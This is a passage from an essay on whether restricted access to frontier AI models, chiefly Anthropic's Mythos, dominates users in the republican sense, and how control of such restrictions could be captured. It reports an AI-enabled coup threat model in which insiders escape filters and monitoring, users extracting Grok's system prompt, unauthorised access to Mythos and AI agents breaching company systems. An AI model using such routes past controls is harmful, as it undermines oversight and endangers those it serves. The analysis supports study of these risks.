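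Anthropic can also act largely at will, since it has "sole discretion" to cut special cyber access over policy violations. Whether it can do so with impunity depends on who the user is. The successful protests over Fable 5 show that Anthropic faces some consequences for unpopular decisions. But the developers who protested knew about the practice only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and there were a lot of them. A single security researcher who loses access has much less influence. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, could make a similar decision very expensive. The same contract clause can therefore leave a small user dominated while hardly affecting a large one.

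A company might reply that its users agreed to the terms. Pettit gives an example of the kind of agreement that would prevent domination. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he asks for it immediately and she refuses, she interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions. An access contract is different because the developer writes the instructions and the user can only accept or reject them.

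### Withholding a model and withdrawing one

Pettit's remaining condition, that the victim must be in a position to make the choice, is harder to meet. Before Glasswing, no hospital outside the project's planning could scan its software with Mythos. Pettit thinks that someone who can't take an option is neither free nor unfree in that choice, and that an offer people can refuse adds to their options. On this reasoning, Glasswing gave its members a new choice and left everyone else with the choices they had before. It is then hard to see how withholding Mythos from outsiders dominates them.

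Withdrawal is different because it can leave a hospital worse off than if it had never joined. By then the hospital may have cancelled its old security contract, trained its engineers to use Mythos and planned its repairs around the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes how Frank Lovett, in his early work, tied domination to the difficulty of leaving a relationship. An employee who can easily find an equally good job doesn't depend much on the boss, and likewise a hospital that could switch to an equally good model in an afternoon wouldn't depend much on Anthropic.

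Withholding a model can also worsen choices that people already had. Suppose two small companies check other firms' software for flaws, and a developer admits only one of them to its access programme. The other company has the same tools as before, but its customers now have a good reason to leave. Nobody had a right to the new model, but the developer has gained the power to decide which company does well.

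The strength of the complaint depends largely on whether a refused company can go elsewhere. Ingham and Lovett argue that a monopolist who can refuse to sell dominates its customers, while sellers in a perfectly competitive market do not, because a customer refused by one can buy from another. By December 2026 a defender could apply to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which weakens the complaint against each company. The complaint still has some force because both companies check applicants, and an applicant distrusted by one may have trouble with the other.

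Hamilton considers a similar reply about social media, that people who dislike an algorithm can stop using it. He answers that Google's services are so widespread that avoiding them would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, even for work. Most people can still avoid frontier models more easily than that. If that changes, being refused access could shut somebody out of a profession, when in April 2026 it would have been a disappointment.

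Some philosophers worry about "cheap domination", where the definition of domination is so broad that it covers trivial things, such as a stranger's power to take the last seat in a café. Pettit deals with this partly by focusing on basic liberties, including speech, association and the freedom to change occupation. Being unable to keep a water system secure or carry on a trade may be a serious loss of freedom, whereas being unable to get a slightly better chatbot to write a birthday poem is not. Developers have built vetted access for uses of the first kind.

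### How much does probability matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view that freedom is the absence of interference, think republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with the slave's position. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain the alternative view that possible interference reduces freedom in proportion to how probable it would be if the person tried to act. On this view, the calculation must also cover combinations of actions. The slave may be able to insult his master and may be able to walk into town, but he probably can't do the first and then the second. So he has fewer combinations open to him than a free man, even on a day when nobody stops him from doing anything.

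The same goes for a security company that uses Mythos and wants to criticise Anthropic before Congress. If the company would lose access for criticising Anthropic, it can keep using Mythos or speak out, but not both. If Anthropic's managers are fair-minded and would never retaliate, it can do both. On Carter and Kramer's view, then, a benevolent controller leaves people freer than a vindictive one with the same powers, so motive matters a good deal.

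The chance of wrongful interference is the chance that a controller will want to interfere, multiplied by the chance that it would succeed if it wanted to.

| Controller | Chance of wanting to interfere | Chance of succeeding if it wants to | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, with hardly any checks | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Less trustworthy, with strong checks | 30% | 3% | 0.9% |

If only the probability of interference matters, users are equally free under both controllers. Republican theorists prefer the strong checks. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) deny that this preference ignores probability. They want the chance of non-interference to be as high as possible in every scenario, even the one where the powerful party turns hostile, however unlikely that is.

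There are good reasons to side with the republicans on access to AI. If the trustworthy controller's intentions change, the risk to its users goes from 0.9% to 90%, possibly overnight, while under the other controller it can't go above 3%. The 1% is also mostly a guess, because outsiders know little about a company's intentions. They can learn more about the checks by reading a contract or seeing what happens to people who appeal.

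Power can also do damage without anyone using it. Ingham and Lovett describe a wife whose husband could forbid her to take a job under traditional family law. She is certain he never would, but employers don't know that, so they are less inclined to recruit her. Since she expects this, she has less reason to train. Her confidence in her husband would solve the problem only if everybody else shared it and knew that the others did too. A start-up that builds a product on a restricted model may face the same problem. Its founders may know and trust the developer, but an investor who doesn't will still ask what happens if access stops.

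Ingham and Lovett turn this into a test by asking whether anybody would behave differently if it became common knowledge that the powerful party would never interfere. If investors would put in more money, or researchers would criticise the developer more openly, the power is already affecting people. Carter could count the lost investment as an ordinary obstacle, but he would then have to trace it to the same power that worries republicans.

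The two sides are closer in practice than this dispute suggests. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, says he and Kramer were criticising the republicans' definition of freedom, not their political proposals. Kramer thinks that for anyone who wants to make oppression less likely, "the best route will typically be to minimize the accumulation of such powers". Small risks also add up. A controller with a 1% chance of turning hostile each year has almost a 10% chance of doing so at least once in ten years, if the years are independent.

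### Is everybody dominated by everybody else?

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) makes a more radical objection. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could control him together, though none could alone. He argues that republicans must call this slave dominated, because only the masters' good will protects him and republicans don't accept good will as protection. But almost everyone is in a similar position. The customers in a café could together throw out the next person to walk in, and usually only their decency stops them.

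Simpson argues that the state can't solve this problem. It can protect people from one another, but then somebody has to control the state. Republicans give that job to the citizens, who must be able to resist their government. But citizens who together are strong enough to do that are also strong enough to crush any individual. If Simpson is right, nobody could ever be free in the republican sense, and there would be little point in complaining that Anthropic in particular dominates its users.

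Lovett and Pettit reply that a group doesn't have an ability just because its members could conceivably coordinate. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could conceivably attack her together, but they would both have to want to, know this about each other, and share a plan. Finding out whether a neighbour was interested would be risky. So a random pair of neighbours has no real ability to attack her, even if both would like to. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century each knew that the others would help to force out a Black customer, so together they dominated any Black person who might come in, even on days when they did nothing.

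Ingham and Lovett reach a similar conclusion using game theory. Their model starts with one powerful person, who will interfere if he wants the outcome at least as much as he minds the effort or punishment involved. A slave owner may only have to walk across his lawn in the heat and speak to his foreman. A man who locked his flatmate in the house would face years in prison, so only a very strange man would do it, and people sensibly live as though their flatmates aren't like that. When two people have to act together, there can be an equilibrium, a stable pattern of expectations, in which neither acts, however much both want the result, because each expects the other not to. In that case they lack the ability to interfere.

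These replies seem to me right about cafés and parks, but they give little comfort about an AI developer.

A company can already coordinate its actions. Its managers give instructions, its staff follow them and its servers can apply a new setting to every user at once. The cost of interfering can also be low. If cutting off a critic would only lose a developer a $100,000 contract, any management willing to pay that much to be rid of the critic would do it, but hardly any would if the critic could win $50 million in damages.

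The case is harder when there are several developers. While they compete and set their own criteria, they resemble sellers in a competitive market. If they shared a list of rejected users, they could act as a group. Sharing information about suspected attackers is sensible, because otherwise a criminal whom one company catches can move to the next. But it could also leave someone listed by mistake unable to get access from any developer.

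Simpson rightly concludes that freedom depends on civic virtue, and the replies don't refute this. Lovett and Pettit's own answer relies on citizens who will support one another against an abusive government. An appeal board is useless if its members are afraid to rule against the company. Good motives therefore matter in the people who check a controller as well as in the controller.

### What about domination by attackers?

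A restriction like Glasswing also protects people from domination. A criminal who has broken into a hospital's network can cut off access to its records whenever he likes, and may well never face a court. He meets Pettit's conditions at least as clearly as Anthropic does. If releasing Mythos to everyone would have put many more criminals in that position, that was a worse danger than Anthropic's power, and republicans had a strong reason to support withholding the model.

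Republican political theorists face this problem in their account of the state. People need a government strong enough to protect them from one another, but such a government is also strong enough to dominate them. Pettit therefore wants a state that protects its citizens without dominating them.

The need for protection justifies only the powers that protection requires. To stop attackers, a developer has to be able to turn away suspicious applicants, suspend an account quickly and keep some details of its filters secret. It doesn't need to be the final judge of whether a suspension was fair. The police can arrest a suspect without a hearing, but they have to bring him before a judge soon afterwards, so they can act fast but can't hold people for as long as they like.

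The people a restriction protects are also often not the people it puts in the developer's power. A patient who has probably never heard of Mythos benefits when attackers can't get it, while the burden falls on a researcher whom Anthropic wrongly refuses. The patient's safety may well justify some burden on the researcher, but it is not a reason to deny the researcher a hearing.

### Should institutions assume the worst of people?

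David Hume argued in "Of the Independency of Parliament" (1741) that people designing a constitution should follow the maxim that "every man must be supposed a knave", someone who cares only about his private interest. Hume didn't believe that everyone was a knave, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He explained this by arguing that people behave worse in groups. A person acting alone worries about his reputation, but a member of a party can count on its approval for anything that helps it. This is a reason for caution about a company whose staff share a strong sense of mission, because they may approve of one another's decisions too easily.

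James Madison discussed how to put such caution into practice in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed American constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. Since neither is the case, a government must be able to control the people and must also control itself. Madison thought elections were the main safeguard, but he also proposed dividing power among separate offices and giving each officeholder the means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that ambition would "counteract ambition".

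Dividing power doesn't automatically help someone who wants access to a model. Anthropic and the US government both review applications for the top tier of the cyber programme, an arrangement that resembles Madison's division of power. Madison's separate offices protect citizens because one office can block another's action against them. But the action that harms an applicant is usually a refusal, and a second reviewer who can also refuse is one more reviewer the applicant has to satisfy. An applicant would be protected only by a reviewer who could overturn the company's refusal and had no reason to fear the company for doing so.

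Pettit wants checks on power, but he thinks Hume's maxim can do harm if designers take it too literally. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues against building rules around the worst people, because most officials do their jobs reasonably well for decent reasons. If they face heavy penalties and constant surveillance, they learn that nobody expects decency from them. They may start to calculate what they can get away with or protect one another from inspectors, and some of the best may leave.

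"A Fine Is a Price" (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, gives this some support. It reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. Six centres introduced a small fine for lateness. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt bad about keeping the teachers waiting seem to have decided they were now paying for the extra time. Parents facing a small fine are in a very different position from executives running a frontier model, so the experiment shows only that the effect Pettit fears can happen.

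A developer could make a similar mistake with vetted access. If it fined its reviewers for every attacker they let in, the reviewers would protect themselves by refusing anyone unusual, including a small clinic with incomplete paperwork. Pettit would first choose suitable people and limit their options. He would then use rewards and penalties that support the good reasons they already have, such as public credit for careful work, and keep severe sanctions for the few who don't respond to anything milder. So motive still matters for deciding whom to put in charge.

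Pettit gives a good argument against harsh penalties and constant suspicion, but a weak one against letting someone overrule the people in charge. Judges have to give reasons and face appeals, and few of them feel accused of dishonesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar debate about carers, who have great power over their dependents. Some feminist philosophers object that republicans make all such relationships look suspect. One answer is that, with laws against abuse in place, people can reasonably ignore the possibility of an abusive carer in ordinary life, and a good carer can go on exactly as before.

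### Control that others can contest

Under the republican argument, a developer may keep control over access as long as the people subject to that control can challenge how it is used before an authority the developer can't simply ignore. Publishing the weights of Mythos would end the developer's control, but it would also give attackers access to the model.

Republican theorists disagree about what it takes to prevent domination. In his early work, Lovett argued that power stops dominating people when effective rules, known to everybody, reliably constrain it. Even a ruling group that writes the rules in its own favour dominates people less once independent judges enforce them. By this standard, Anthropic's published tiers and criteria are an improvement on a private list of favoured partners, though the company still interprets them itself. Pettit thinks the people affected also need a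 share in controlling the power, because a company could publish a rule excluding all its competitors and apply it consistently. His standard seems better for AI access, since a developer isn't very constrained by rules it can quickly rewrite.

No set of rules will settle every case. Ingham and Lovett point out that popular control moves discretion from officials to majorities without getting rid of it. Similarly, a developer that handed its hardest decisions to an outside board would move discretion to the board, which would then need someone to answer to. This is a reason to spread the power to correct mistakes among several bodies rather than look for one that everybody can trust completely.

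Hamilton adds that the people who need a say often live in different countries from the company. He wants citizens to be able to contest an AI system's decisions by appealing to another automated system or to a human authority, and he thinks this will require cross-border institutions such as the European Union. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by June. The people who run a water company outside the United States can't vote in American elections, and an American regulator has no particular duty to listen to them.

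To contest a developer's decision, a user has to know about it, learn enough of the reasons to answer them, and reach someone with the authority to reverse it. The reversal also has to come in time to be useful. A hospital that wins its appeal six months after an attack has gained very little, and a researcher who doesn't know that a model is giving weakened answers can't appeal at all.

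## How could control pass from a well-meaning developer to someone else?

A hospital that relies on Mythos depends on whoever runs Anthropic, and in a few years they may not be the people who gave it access. Capture happens when control over a restriction passes to someone who will repurpose it. Someone could buy the company or replace its leaders. An insider could exempt himself from rules that bind his colleagues, or an intruder could break in. The original staff could also gradually use the restriction for more purposes. Governments can also compel a company, using legal powers that buyers and intruders lack.

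The founders' sincerity reduces only some of these risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has a 2% chance of happening in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one within five years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If sincerity ruled out both abuse by insiders and a gradual change of purpose, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That is a big improvement, but the remaining risk comes from buyers and intruders, whose motives the founders don't control.

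### A new owner

A buyer who wanted to use Anthropic's access programme against a competitor would need enough votes to choose the directors. The directors could then appoint a chief executive who would tell the staff running the programme to refuse certain applicants or tighten the filters on certain accounts. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares, although a trust with a say in choosing its directors may make this harder.

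A new owner can change policy at any company, and an AI company that hosts its model could start refusing customers even if it had never restricted anyone. Some of Glasswing's power therefore comes from hosting and would exist without the restriction. The table compares what a new owner could do on the first day with a model that the company had already released in one of three ways.

| | Open-weight model | Hosted model sold to everyone | Restricted model such as Mythos |
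|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a user | No, because users have copies | Yes | Yes |
| Know who the users are | No | Names and payment details | Checked identities, plus background checks for some |
| Give chosen users weaker answers | No | Only after building filters | Yes, by changing settings |
| Offer favoured users something others lack | No | Only after taking it away from others | Yes |

The last row probably matters most. To make a widely used model exclusive, the new owner would have to take it away from paying customers, who would notice and complain. With Mythos, he would only have to change whom Anthropic refuses, because the public never had the model's full abilities and applicants are used to hearing that Anthropic refuses people for safety reasons.

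A determined owner could build any missing filters or identity checks himself, so inheriting them would mainly save him time. That time matters because building them would give other people a chance to object. He would need engineers, who could ask what the filters were for, warn outsiders or leave, and he would have to explain to customers why they suddenly needed to show identification. If the filters and checks were already running, people would have much less time to object and would see fewer changes that might alert them.

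Legal control doesn't always give an owner or a board practical control. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which had full legal authority over the company, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

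The staff and Microsoft won because OpenAI could hardly operate without them. Employees who can walk out could also resist a bad new owner, which is somewhat reassuring. But the board they defeated was meant to keep the company to its mission, so the outcome is less reassuring about oversight. The crisis doesn't show that anyone took control of a safety restriction. Altman ran the company both before and after it, and a law firm that later reviewed his dismissal concluded that the board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety.

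Elon Musk's companies illustrate the opposite situation, a leader whom hardly anyone can remove. His rocket company SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of the combined company's value at $250 billion. The deal moved a frontier developer into a much larger company, but Musk already owned both, as Tamsut (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, so it is a poor example of control passing to someone new.

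SpaceX's public share offering is more relevant. Musk had 85.1% of the votes when the company filed its plans in May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) described a letter in which investors complained that only holders of a special class of shares could dismiss him as chief executive or chairman. Since he controls those votes, he could be dismissed only if he voted for it. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that this class would elect 51% of the directors as long as even one of its shares existed.

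A founder with this much control can resist shareholders whether they want to weaken safety rules for profit or to stop him from weakening them. The arrangement makes sense for people who depend on the company's models only if they trust the founder and expect him not to change his mind.

### Suppliers and customers

Musk changed his mind about Anthropic. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reports that Musk attacked the company in February and then, in May, leased it Colossus 1, a data centre with about 220,000 AI chips. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". This condition wasn't in the press release, and Roytburg couldn't establish whether it was in the contract. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what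 counts as harm.

A supplier can influence a company's decisions without owning it. If SpaceX threatened to take back the chips, Anthropic might have to choose between serving fewer customers and making a concession, perhaps about who gets access to Mythos. SpaceX could pressure the people who control Anthropic's list of approved users and its filters, though it would not control either itself. If Anthropic didn't restrict access, a supplier could still demand money or better terms, but there would be no decisions about access for it to influence.

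There is no public evidence that Musk has made such a threat, and SpaceX would lose a lot by carrying it out, since its filing valued the contract at $1.25 billion a month. According to Quartz (2026), Musk later said the lease had a 180-day term, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. That would give Anthropic some time to find other chips. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. He thought the uncertainty came less from the provision than from "who's running the provision".

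A buyer can also acquire one of a developer's customers. If a company on the Glasswing list is sold, its new owner may gain access to Mythos without applying or passing the identity and security checks a new applicant would face. The owner inherits the company's approval, trained staff and connections to the model. If anyone could buy the model, the owner would have no reason to acquire a customer to get it.

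SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a popular tool for writing code with AI, shows how a developer can respond to a change of control. Cursor sold its users access to models from several developers, including OpenAI. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion, hoping to gain a strong coding product that could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Verdict reports that the deal closed on 14 August.

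Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would end its contract with Cursor, with a proposed cut-off date of 12 November. In the meantime, OpenAI would not supply Cursor with future models, including Astra, which it was about to release. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

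OpenAI therefore stopped a new owner from inheriting a customer's access, an ability a cautious developer would want. But OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor. The market research firm IDC (2026) expected the decision to weaken Cursor's competitive position and saw it as a sign that OpenAI places strategic value on controlling how its best models reach developers. Anthropic made a similar decision in 2025, when it cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company.

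Cursor was a commercial customer with no special clearance, and by Cursor's own count, OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. Its developers could switch to other models, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen to a company with no alternative.

### An insider who is exempt from the rules

Someone who already runs a frontier developer may only need to ask for an exception to its access restrictions, whereas buying a developer costs many billions of dollars. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a few people could gain "exclusive access" to AI abilities far beyond everyone else's and use them to seize power.

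Part of their argument is that as training costs rise, fewer organisations will be able to afford to build frontier models. Once AI can do most AI research, the first developer to automate its research may pull far ahead of the others. A government might also merge the leading projects into one, to keep their work from terrorists and rival states. The leading project would then have good safety reasons to keep its most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons research, from the public. If progress were fast enough, even a delay of a few months could leave outsiders far behind.

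Access could also become more concentrated inside each project. As models get more dangerous, a developer will probably limit what its own employees can do with them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar doubt that such limits would bind a chief executive, who could demand a model without filters or monitoring, arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. A head of state could make the same demand on grounds of national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse. If AI systems had taken over most of the research, few employees might be left to object, and a staff revolt like the one that brought Altman back would be much less of a threat.

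A restriction is useful to such an insider because it applies to everybody else. An executive who uses a model to look for weaknesses in a competitor's network has a large advantage if only he has the full version, but none if the model is on general sale and the competitor's security team can use it too. To get the same advantage without the restriction, he would have to develop a stronger model in secret or take the existing one from everyone else.

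This is a forecast about AI much more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, and events since then support some parts of it more than others. Within a year, Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability, and by November 2026 it had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model. The evidence that one developer is pulling ahead is weaker, because OpenAI had a cyber model roughly as good as Mythos within weeks. No chief executive or head of state is publicly known to have exempted himself from limits on a frontier model.

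That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because outsiders know little about how companies use their own models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The primer distinguishes between giving a new model to the whole company, to selected teams, and to a few leaders or even the chief executive alone. Restricting access within a company reduces the number of people who might misuse the model, but also the number who could notice misuse by others.

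Internal versions may also have weaker safeguards. In research, developers commonly use "helpful-only" models, which comply with harmful requests because they were never trained to refuse. Stix and colleagues expect some pressure to keep internal safeguards light, since safeguards often make a model less capable. They acknowledge that this part of their analysis is speculative because companies publish little about it.

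In one small incident in early 2025, an insider apparently changed a model's behaviour. Grok 3's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each user's message, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this, and the company blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone.

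If that account is right, one person could alter the answers that a frontier model gave to millions of people. The incident did not involve restricted access, however, and it became public because ordinary users got Grok to reveal its instructions. If only a few executives could use a model, nobody outside that group would be able to do this.

### An intruder

Anthropic lost some control over who could use Mythos on 7 April, the day Glasswing launched. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since that day. Tech Brew (2026) noted that they had access before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government's cyber defence agency.

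Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group had gained unauthorised access to its Mythos model through an outside vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The full extent of the access was still unclear when Jungco described the investigation as ongoing in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

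Vetting had failed to keep unapproved people out, and the public didn't know for two weeks. The intruders could send requests to Mythos, but they did not take control of the restriction. Nothing in the reports suggests that they could approve other users, change the filters or copy the weights. As long as the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its partners ran, Anthropic could still cut off the intruders' access.

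An intruder who reached the access controls would be much more dangerous than someone who stole only the model's weights, because he would control other people's access to the model. He could approve his own account, lift its filters and block a hospital's access shortly before attacking it. He might also find stored requests in which companies had asked Mythos about flaws they hadn't repaired yet. Without the restriction, he would have had to look for those flaws one organisation at a time, and the hospital would have been harder to single out.

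If Anthropic had sold an unfiltered Mythos to everybody, criminals could have used it without breaking in. The restriction keeps out most people who would misuse the model casually, but it also makes the model's controls a better target for someone with more ambitious plans. If one company decides who may use the strongest tools for attack and defence, a hostile government or a group plotting a coup has a reason to pressure the company's managers, bribe its staff or get one of their own people hired there. This is a reasonable prediction about Glasswing, but nobody has publicly shown that it has happened.

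Anthropic's own defences have shown some weakness. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI agents reached the company's business systems in under 12 hours. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) adds that outside researchers ran the agents, and that Anthropic said the agents reached neither source code nor model weights.

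David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought the Mythos leak was bound to happen. Glasswing began with only about 50 organisations, but he estimated that thousands of people inside them probably had access, and every addition made a leak more likely. This is a good argument for a short list, but a short list worsens the insider threat that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, because a few people with exclusive access can do more with it and have fewer colleagues watching them. A developer therefore can't solve both problems just by choosing how many users to admit.

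### The same people with a wider purpose

The original staff already have everything needed to enforce the restriction, so they can repurpose it more easily than any newcomer. For example, a company might build a filter that blocks requests to write attack software. Its designers notice that attackers often ask first how the filter works, so they block those questions too. This affects researchers who study filters, some of whom work for competitors, and the company finds it doesn't miss their business. A year later, someone proposes blocking a wider range of competitors' research as a precaution. Each proposal looks like a modest extension of the previous one, and whoever approves the last one probably doesn't compare it with the original purpose.

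Once the first filter exists, people who want to block competitors' research only have to add a category to it. Without it, they would need a budget, engineers and an argument that convinced sceptical colleagues.

Google, for example, has widened what its policy on military AI allows. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, the company decided not to renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, according to Data Center Dynamics.

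Google removed those promises in February 2025, while Pichai was still in charge. Fortune (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and the senior executive James Manyika defended the new principles by arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, according to The Next Web.

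By spring 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Almost 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, but Fortune (2026) reported that management did not give way this time. The agreement apparently includes limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google can't veto particular uses and must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

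Google dropped its pledge without anyone buying the company or breaking into it. Its leaders may have been sincere both in 2018 and in 2025, having decided that the world had changed. Employees seem to have lost some of their power to stop them in between. But the pledge limited Google itself, so dropping it didn't turn an access restriction against anybody. The reported clause about filters is closer to repurposing, because it requires Google to change filters it built to prevent misuse to suit a customer. Google hasn't given up every limit, since it withdrew from a Pentagon programme to develop drone swarms.

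Anthropic has loosened Glasswing's rules since April, but Fable 5's filters also hindered people building competing AI. This happened without a new owner, rogue insider or intruder.

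## What happened when the US government took a hand in these restrictions?

A government can order a developer to change who can use its model, and the US government gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026. The two had already been in conflict for months, at first over something other than Mythos.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk"

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to sign unless the agreement ruled out mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*). President Donald Trump responded in February by ordering all federal agencies to stop using the company's models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using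 Claude in government work. Officials usually reserve that label for foreign adversaries (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*).

Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was retaliating against it. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that a federal judge blocked the order to end all government use and parts of the designation in March, and that the government appealed. An appeals panel seemed more sympathetic to the Pentagon. IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the panel weighed Anthropic's possible losses against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The judges also wanted a quick final decision.

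In this dispute, Anthropic was restricting the government, which wanted the restriction removed. The government didn't need export law because it was a very large customer and could influence many others. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating by contract gives a huge amount of power to the agency that negotiates the contract, and that the agency's position then becomes the administration's policy in practice.

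The policy didn't hold for long. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, agencies across the government wanted to use it, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, soon did. By late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation.

### Who should get Mythos next?

In the same week, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have raised the total from roughly 50 to 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reported reasons. Officials were worried about misuse, and the unapproved users who had got into Mythos on its first day probably added to that worry. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without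 making the model worse for the government.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint," and said the company was discussing additional members with the government. Outsiders had already suspected that a chip shortage was one reason Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. Now the government was reportedly citing the same shortage as a reason to keep Mythos from companies that Anthropic wanted to admit.

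Unlike the worry about misuse, the worry about computing power doesn't fit the purpose of Glasswing, because making a water company wait so that the NSA gets faster answers doesn't make the company safer. If the report is accurate, officials wanted to use a list meant to keep attackers out to reserve capacity for themselves, which would be a mild case of repurposing. The evidence for this is an anonymous official's account, and there may have been more to the argument. A government using Mythos to repair its own networks also has a fair claim to reliable service.

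The reports describe an objection that was not backed by a legal order. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members, twice the number the White House had opposed. Outsiders don't know whether the objection delayed their admission or whether officials had a say in choosing them.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day of that announcement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a framework that lets a developer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with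 the government to choose those partners.

This screening before release is voluntary. Under section 3(c), that part of the order cannot be read to authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers could therefore decline, which would leave gaps in the government's coverage. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also calls the order voluntary in form but thinks it builds "significant institutional architecture", including the NSA's benchmarks.

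Section 3(c) says the order creates no licensing power, but it doesn't stop an agency from using a power it already has under another law. Section 5 preserves those existing powers and says the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court. So when the Commerce Department demanded a licence on other grounds ten days later, a developer that had relied on the word "voluntary" would have had little legal basis for complaint.

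### The letter of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide Fable or Mythos to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, based on a copy of the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

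That evening Anthropic switched off both models for every customer worldwide. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

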